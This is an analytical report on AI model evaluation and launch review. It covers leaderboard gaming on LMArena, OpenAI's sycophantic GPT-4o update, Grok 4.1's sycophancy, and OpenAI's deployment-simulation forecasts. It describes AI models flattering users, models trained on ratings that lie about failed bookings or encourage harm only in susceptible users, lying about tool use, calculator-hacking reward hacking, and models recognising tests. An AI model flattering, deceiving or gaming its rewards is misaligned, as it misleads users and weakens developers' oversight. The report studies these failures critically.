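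LMArena released more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons. The entry's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). LMArena also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported.

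The votes were real and showed that people on the site preferred the customised version's answers, but not that it was more capable. They provided little information about the model that Meta gave to developers.

### The dispute over private testing

Meta had also chosen its entry from many candidates. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million comparisons on Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the months before Llama 4, and ten from Google. Providers could test several variants at once and publish the score of only one.

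To see how much chance could affect the scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, an AI company where many of them worked. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a provider can exploit this noise by publishing only the higher score. The two sides disagree mainly about how much this raises a score. Singh and colleagues' simulated gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ.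 It estimated that choosing the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points when each has 3,000 votes.

A rough calculation supports LMArena on the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high. The effect is larger with fewer votes. The interval for Cohere's copies was about ±21 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would be rated about 21 points too high. LMArena adds that this inflation shrinks as new votes arrive after release.

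New votes don't correct for the voters' tastes, however. LMArena argues that any substantial rise in score must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help providers find their best one. This holds only if the variant voters like most is also the best for other purposes. The Llama 4 entry suggests that a provider can gain a lot by tailoring a model to the voters, and testing 27 variants would help it find out what they like.

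The sides also disagree about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. To test how much this data helps, they fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and a fixed set of questions, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. The objection is fair, but the experiment is still good evidence that training on the site's data can raise a benchmark score much more than general ability.

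One apparent conflict comes from different definitions of "open". LMArena says that open models make up 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. The paper reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models that publish only their weights, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number.

Singh and colleagues say that only a few preferred providers knew they could test many variants, and they found no private models from academic labs. LMArena says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider may submit as many variants as the site has room for, and that it helped Cohere test nine models before release. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and Cohere competes on it.

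LMArena doesn't deny that providers test variants privately or that it publishes only the scores of released models. Willison criticised its first response for avoiding the paper's central point, that the arrangement rewards providers for trying many variants and hiding the weaker results. LMArena has since said it would state explicitly that all providers may test several variants, and would mark retired models. If a provider tests more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena plans to label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in.

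*The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps its main claims in the version accepted by the machine learning conference NeurIPS. That version's abstract adds that the provider with 27 private variants released one model, which took second place. LMArena's reply was still on its current website, Arena, in August 2026. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every variant's score and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. LMArena's announced changes include neither measure. Its provisional label would warn readers about luck in the first votes, but it wouldn't show how many variants the provider had discarded or how those had scored.

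## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become noticeably more sycophantic. Users' approval was one of the rewards in its training and a main reason for launching it. The launch is unusually well documented for a failed release of an AI assistant, mainly in OpenAI's short post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025) and its fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

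### From release to rollback

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the release |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its system prompt late at night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A developer can change it within hours because this doesn't require retraining the model, but the effect is limited.

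The model's flattery was easy to notice. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

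### A new reward from users' ratings

OpenAI trains its updates using reinforcement learning with several rewards for things such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

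Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

It is easy to see how changes could pass separate tests and fail together. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of a primary score P and a user-approval score U:

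R = wP + (1 − w)U

Suppose also that a flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower than an honest one on P and 1 point higher on U. Its advantage in total reward is then (1 − w) − 0.4w, or 1 − 1.4w. With w at 0.9, the advantage is −0.26, so training favours honesty. Two changes that each lower w by 0.1 look safe when tested separately, because the advantage is still −0.12. Together they lower w to 0.7, which raises the advantage to +0.02, so training favours flattery.

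The primary score has not changed in this example and still ranks the honest answer higher. A developer who tracked both scores during training might therefore see one fall as the other rose. OpenAI did not report in either post how its separate rewards changed.

OpenAI also did not explain how it turned ratings into a reward. A standard preference model learns from pairs of answers, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the ratings, and that the policy overoptimised against it. This is plausible, but OpenAI has confirmed neither part.

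Such a model would learn from an unusual sample. Lambert points out that people mostly click thumbs-down in frustration, and he wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. The people rating the answers also wrote the prompts, and Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that this leads to sycophancy.

Comparison data fits this only partly. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and they strongly favoured validation of invalid moral claims. Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged answers to their own prompts, but their preference for such validation was much weaker. This may be because a paid worker cares less about being right than someone who has brought a real quarrel to the assistant.

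### What each test measured and returned

| Test | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Conversations between experienced staff and the model | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough for the update to go on to the A/B test |
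| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Positive |

The offline evaluations tested behaviour, but none of the launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already included an instruction to avoid it. OpenAI was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of launch review. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

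The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on malicious users, and flattery harms people who use the product as intended. OpenAI also evaluated hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. It published no separate safety results for the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the candidates in the A/B test were those that scored highest for intelligence and safety, so the update had presumably scored well on both.

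The two accounts differ on how clearly the expert testers warned of the problem. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy.

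Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. Either way, the company's leaders had a warning from the people assigned to judge the model's manner and favourable numbers from the other tests. They launched because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

### How the same approval counted several times

OpenAI used the A/B test to choose among versions of the update as well as to check the final model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions, narrowed them to a handful, and released those to some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

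Users' approval therefore affected the outcome at three points. Thumbs ratings helped train HH, user reactions in the A/B test, including thumbs ratings, helped select it from the finalists, and the same test results were then the argument for launching it. A larger A/B test would only have made the case for HH look stronger, because the extra users would probably have liked flattery too.

After the launch, OpenAI's most vocal users disliked the update, but the published accounts do not show what most users thought. An A/B test averages over everyone in it, and people who enjoyed the praise had little reason to complain in public. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was better for most uses and worse only for personal reflection and debate. OpenAI gave a different explanation, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions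 with ChatGPT change over time. Users who like praise at first may find it irritating after many answers.

### How strongly the evidence points to the ratings

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and has not published an ablation, in which a developer removes one change, retrains the model and compares the results. The published evidence therefore doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, the other changes or their combination. OpenAI said that memory had made the effects worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

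Hill and Valentino-DeVries state the cause more firmly, writing that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports the first explanation, but the article describes no experiment that isolates the effect.

The version that OpenAI restored is a reason for doubt. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding.

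If GG was sycophantic without the new reward, the reward cannot have been the only cause. But GG may have learned from users' ratings in some other way. OpenAI said in its first post that it regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach models to apply its principles. It specified only in its second post that the April update had added a new reward based on that feedback.

The rollback therefore did not end the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so these cases do not measure the harm it did. They also do not by themselves establish that ChatGPT caused the crises.

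Lambert calls the episode a training and evaluation error, rejecting some observers' suspicion that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. He says that the people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories are not thinking about user retention. But the company's process could select for retention even if none of them intended it. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure inside OpenAI, and HH had done well on it.

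The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that developers deliberately trained for sycophancy after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personality. This is one person's account, and it does not explain why the April version was worse than its predecessors.

### Whether people rate good advice more highly

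OpenAI's explanation depends on the claim that users' approval can favour worse answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with advice about personal conflicts. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts by people whom members of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

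They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged their side to be wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers made the chatbot either sycophantic or not, and the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

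The table compares participants who got sycophantic advice with those who did not. The last two rows give the difference in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | Imagined conflict, labelled as human or AI advice (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
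| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rating of the advice's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received non-sycophantic advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

In all three experiments, the sycophantic adviser would have won an A/B test that tracked ratings and return visits. Cheng and colleagues argue that these preferences create a feedback loop, because developers train models for immediate satisfaction and have little reason to remove a trait that keeps people coming back.

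Whether the advice had a warm or neutral tone made no significant difference to how much it changed people's judgement. This is relevant to the April launch because some expert testers were mostly worried about tone. A developer could make a model sound more restrained without making its advice less sycophantic.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer affirmation to criticism, but not that they prefer flattery to tactful, balanced advice. Only the imagined conflicts came with an outside verdict, so in the real ones some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Immediately after a single interaction, participants said whether they would return, so the experiments cannot show whether they would still have liked the flattery a month later.

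Other evidence suggests that approval and return visits can be misleading in real use. The Decoder reports that Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some that had undermined users' ability to make decisions, though users had at first rated such conversations positively. When OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but either way a rise in usage is poor evidence that users are doing well.

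### Training on simulated users' ratings

Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings. Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained one on ratings from simulated users, as they describe in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers.

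They trained it with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, as thumbs ratings are. After each round, they collected ratings of the new policy's answers and trained again. The conversations covered four situations:

- A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as drug use.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails.
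- A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a politically charged question.

The starting model behaved well in nearly all the conversations except some in the third group. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the policy began giving harmful answers within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views and told users that failed bookings had gone through. Users rated these false confirmations well because they could not see that the bookings had failed.

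Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so the researchers next made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The policy learned to recognise them from the descriptions in their prompts. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Random checks can easily miss this. If 2% of users always get harmful answers and a tester reads 50 conversations chosen at random, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them is harmful. An A/B test is worse, because the affected users approve of their answers, which raises the average rating.

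Standard tests did not reliably find the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark on the trained policies. Scores often barely changed even when all users had rewarded bad behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the starting model's.

The researchers also tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

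These experiments show what training on exploitable ratings can produce, but not how many real users give such ratings. The researchers designed the ratings so that harmful answers would often score higher, and they acknowledge that the third situation is unrealistic. The result for the 2% is harder to dismiss because it depends on only a few such users, and it also held when the prompts did not describe them as gullible. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

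The April update failed more visibly, and its flattery was so obvious that users complained within two days. The fault could have lasted much longer if the model had flattered only susceptible users. ChatGPT's memory could supply the kind of personal detail that the simulated prompts contained, but there is no evidence that GPT-4o had learned to identify such users.

### What OpenAI changed in its launch review

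After the rollback, OpenAI made several commitments about future launches:

- Problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, can block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good.
- Launch review will include evaluations of sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing will carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
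- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first commitment matters most for the conflict in April, because the company had heard its testers' doubts but had no rule that let them outweigh favourable metrics. A sycophancy evaluation would probably have caught HH, whose flattery was obvious, but it would be less help with faults that nobody has thought to measure.

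In its first post, OpenAI said that it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on users' ratings. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction would help if people tire of flattery, but it would help less if satisfaction is measured by whether they keep returning, since people who have become dependent on the chatbot return too.

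Commercial pressure also remained. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### A sycophancy score in training and testing

That safer version was GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI graded the model's answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training. It then measured how sycophantic the finished models were and reported the results as evidence that the training had worked.

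In the table, gpt-5-main is the fast model that answers most questions, and gpt-5-thinking is the slower reasoning model. Lower scores are better. The percentages for the offline tests are calculated from the scores.

| Model | Measurement | Score | Change from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Offline evaluation | 0.145 | – |
| gpt-5-main | Offline evaluation | 0.052 | −64% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Offline evaluation | 0.040 | −72% |
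| gpt-5-main | Live use, free accounts | Not given | −69% |
| gpt-5-main | Live use, paid accounts | Not given | −75% |

The live figures are preliminary and come from a random sample of answers in early A/B tests. They are encouraging because a model that had only learned to handle test-like prompts should have improved less with real users. However, the two measurements are not strictly comparable, since the offline evaluation used fixed messages that could provoke a bad answer, while the live one estimated how common sycophancy was in ordinary use.

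Using live conversations also does not prevent grading errors. OpenAI does not state whether the grader that supplied the reward also produced the offline or live results. If it did, and if it detected gushing praise but not quieter kinds of validation, training could have replaced the praise with quieter validation while both measurements still improved. A held-out grader, or people who had no part in the training, could test for this.

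*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, makes a similar objection. It grants that subtler sycophancy is a large short-term improvement on the blatant kind, but warns that training against one measured behaviour may teach a model to flatter people without their noticing. The booking experiment is a small example of such a shift, but there is no direct evidence that one happened in GPT-5.

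Assessments from outside OpenAI suggest that at least part of the improvement is real. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. An MIT laboratory found that the model did significantly better in simulated crises but still did poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These studies looked at people in distress, so they reveal little about everyday flattery.

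OpenAI updated the default model again on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to distressed users by 65–80%. OpenAI also introduced new tests, including one for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and used language models to grade the answers.

The latest figures come from a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. In outside studies, researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, found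 GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

Even a failure rate of 1% per response would affect about 40% of conversations with 50 responses if failures were independent. Failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would go wrong, but those that did would contain several bad answers. The head of the Stanford laboratory had also found GPT-5 weakest in long conversations, because it could not recognise harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges.

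## What tests before launch caught and missed in other releases

The same kind of user approval influenced both the training of the GPT-4o update and the decision to launch it. Finding out how common this is requires other releases for which the developer has published the test results, what happened after launch, and what caused it. Only a few developers have published all three.

### A verbal habit that no test measured

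After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across several mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for the cause.

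The first clue was that mentions of goblins clustered in the "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI then took answers to the same training task and compared the rewards for those with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for answers with the creature words.

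OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. According to OpenAI, a rewarded habit can carry over to other situations, and developers reinforce it when they reuse the model's answers as training data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but its fine-tuning data contained many answers with the words, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Hahm and colleagues had deliberately produced the same kind of spread with the word "AI".

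The evidence for the reward's role is good, though OpenAI doesn't describe retraining a model without the reward. Answers that mention a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness, so the higher scores don't show that the word itself raised them. Pairs of answers that differed only in the creature could have settled this, but a policy would learn to mention goblins either way.

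OpenAI's evaluation scores did not fall when the model developed a habit of mentioning goblins. One goblin in one answer is harmless, so a test that grades answers one at a time would not mark it down. The problem shows only when someone counts goblins across thousands of answers. The habit came from the Nerdy reward, but the tests missed it because they did not measure it. OpenAI does not say that it also used this reward as a launch test. If it had, the goblins would probably have raised the score.

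OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to use a written instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, its coding tool.

### Grok 4.1, preferred and more sycophantic

xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the launch announcement, explains that the company used reasoning models as judges to supply the reward for style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. For two weeks before the launch, it gave preliminary versions to a growing share of users and ran blind comparisons on live traffic. Grok 4.1 won 64.78% of them against the previous production model, a lead of about 106 Elo points. It also took first place on LMArena's leaderboard, where Grok 4 had been 33rd.

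xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported less favourable results on the same day. Lower rates are better.

| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Dishonesty rate (MASK) | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The sycophancy test, from Sharma and colleagues, measures how often a model accepts a wrong answer that the user suggests to a factual question. For example, the user might ask for the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate and suggest nitrogen. MASK has 1,000 questions that give the model a reason to lie. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model treats as true when asked separately. With this many questions, each MASK rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the six-point rise is probably real, but the three-point rise could be chance.

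The model card also states that training against dishonesty and sycophancy reduced both in Grok 4.1. Both rates rose, but the claim could still be true if xAI compared the model with a version of Grok 4.1 that lacked this training. The card gives no figures for such a version.

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. xAI did test Grok 4.1 for sycophancy before launch, and released it even though it did much worse than Grok 4. A separate test can prevent a bad launch only if the developer counts a bad result against strong preference results.

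The results are consistent with Grok 4.1 having won its comparisons by agreeing with people, but neither document attributes the rise in sycophancy to a reward. The comparisons also used preliminary versions, and the "previous production model" may not have been the version of Grok 4 in the card.

Between 17 and 20 November, users found that Grok would praise Elon Musk, who founded xAI, in implausible terms. VentureBeat's *Grok 4.1 Fast's compelling dev access and Agent Tools API overshadowed by* reports that Grok called him fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein. Grok was often far more critical when users put Bill Gates's name in the same prompts. The sycophancy test could hardly have predicted this, because it measures whether a model accepts a user's wrong answer to a factual question, not whether it flatters a third person.

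xAI later made its penalties for such behaviour more explicit. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), a language model judges how severe an undesirable behaviour is, and the policy's reward falls accordingly. As with GPT-5's sycophancy reward, a test of the result needs a different judge or, like MASK, a comparison with the model's own answers elsewhere.

### Faults that came from the servers

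Users can also see worse answers when nothing about the model has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers between early August and mid-September 2025:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs.
- A wrong setting made improbable words likely, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
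- A change to the code that selects each next word exposed a compiler bug, which sometimes discarded the most probable word.

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers then increased that share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

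Anthropic admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture" what users were reporting. It says this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. A rough calculation shows how easily tests can miss such a fault. If misrouting spoils half of the answers it affects, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, while a 1,000-question test has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Misrouting 16% could lower accuracy by up to 8 points, but only a test run on the production servers at the time would have shown it. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

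InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes in March and April 2026, none of which altered the model's weights, each affected different users at different times.

No reward or preference model played a part in either case, but the complaints looked much like those that follow a badly trained update, because people noticed only that the assistant had become worse. A drop in quality after a launch is therefore not evidence of overoptimisation until someone has ruled out a fault in the system around the model.

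### Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations

Case studies can show why one test failed, but measuring how well tests predict behaviour requires forecasting many behaviours and then counting what happened. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

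One method forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release by replaying real conversations with it. The method takes a random sample of conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. A grader, in this case GPT-5 with a separate prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, labels the new answers, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real answers.

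Realistic prompts matter because models can often tell a test from ordinary use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% in every conventional test set they tried. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of samples. Apollo, an outside tester, could not rule out that the model behaved better in the tests than it would in use.

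The forecasts covered 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about tool use. For nine of them, OpenAI already had a conventional test made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three successive releases, the researchers compared how often each method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common.

| Change in the real rate | Replayed conversations | Difficult prompts |
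|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 correct | 7 of 13 correct |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 correct | 9 of 14 correct |

Replaying conversations was clearly better than the difficult prompts at predicting large changes, but neither method did much better than chance on small ones. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors on large changes concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change. The real rates were at most a few answers in 100,000, too low for that test to detect.

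Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 answers, with the rates for its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
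| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly anticipated that the rate of lying about tools would triple. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast implied that the problem had nearly disappeared, but it became three times as common.

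OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the releases studied. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts over all 20 categories were no better than assuming that the model would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66). They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but less accurate in most of the others.

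The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, but any method that separates common behaviours from rare ones will score well, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Landesberg found the same weakness in judges whose scores varied more with the prompt than with the answer.

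Most of the large errors seem to have come from the simulation, not from changes in what people asked. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates should have matched those in real use, but some were far off. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate the answers differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since corrected this.

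The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which makes the study more credible than most evaluations that developers publish about themselves. They revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and reported two of their own errors, and correcting these made their method look worse.

#### The same grader before and after

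The study used the same GPT-5 graders to produce both the forecasts and the outcomes, a weakness that registration does not address. If a grader recognises only half the cases of some behaviour, the predicted and observed rates will both be half the true rate, and the forecast will still look accurate. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well OpenAI can predict its graders' labels. OpenAI had validated the graders earlier, but people would need to check a sample of real answers to find out how many cases the graders miss in current models.

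This would matter more if OpenAI also used the graders in training, because a model that had learned to evade them would look better in both the simulation and real use.

#### What the simulation leaves out

OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A replay of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million. The sample also excluded business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files. Each replay covers a single answer, so it can't show a user's dependence growing over weeks, although the researchers found no clear benefit from simulating several turns.

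Besides counting known behaviours, the researchers had an automated auditor search the replayed conversations for new ones. In a retrospective test, the auditor would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It was the only new form of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period.

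Mentions of goblins spread during the same months, but they don't appear in the study because the auditor looked only for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI notes that the method could predict any property of a model's answers, and simply comparing word counts would probably have revealed a 175% increase. Someone would still have to decide which differences between two models are worth investigating.

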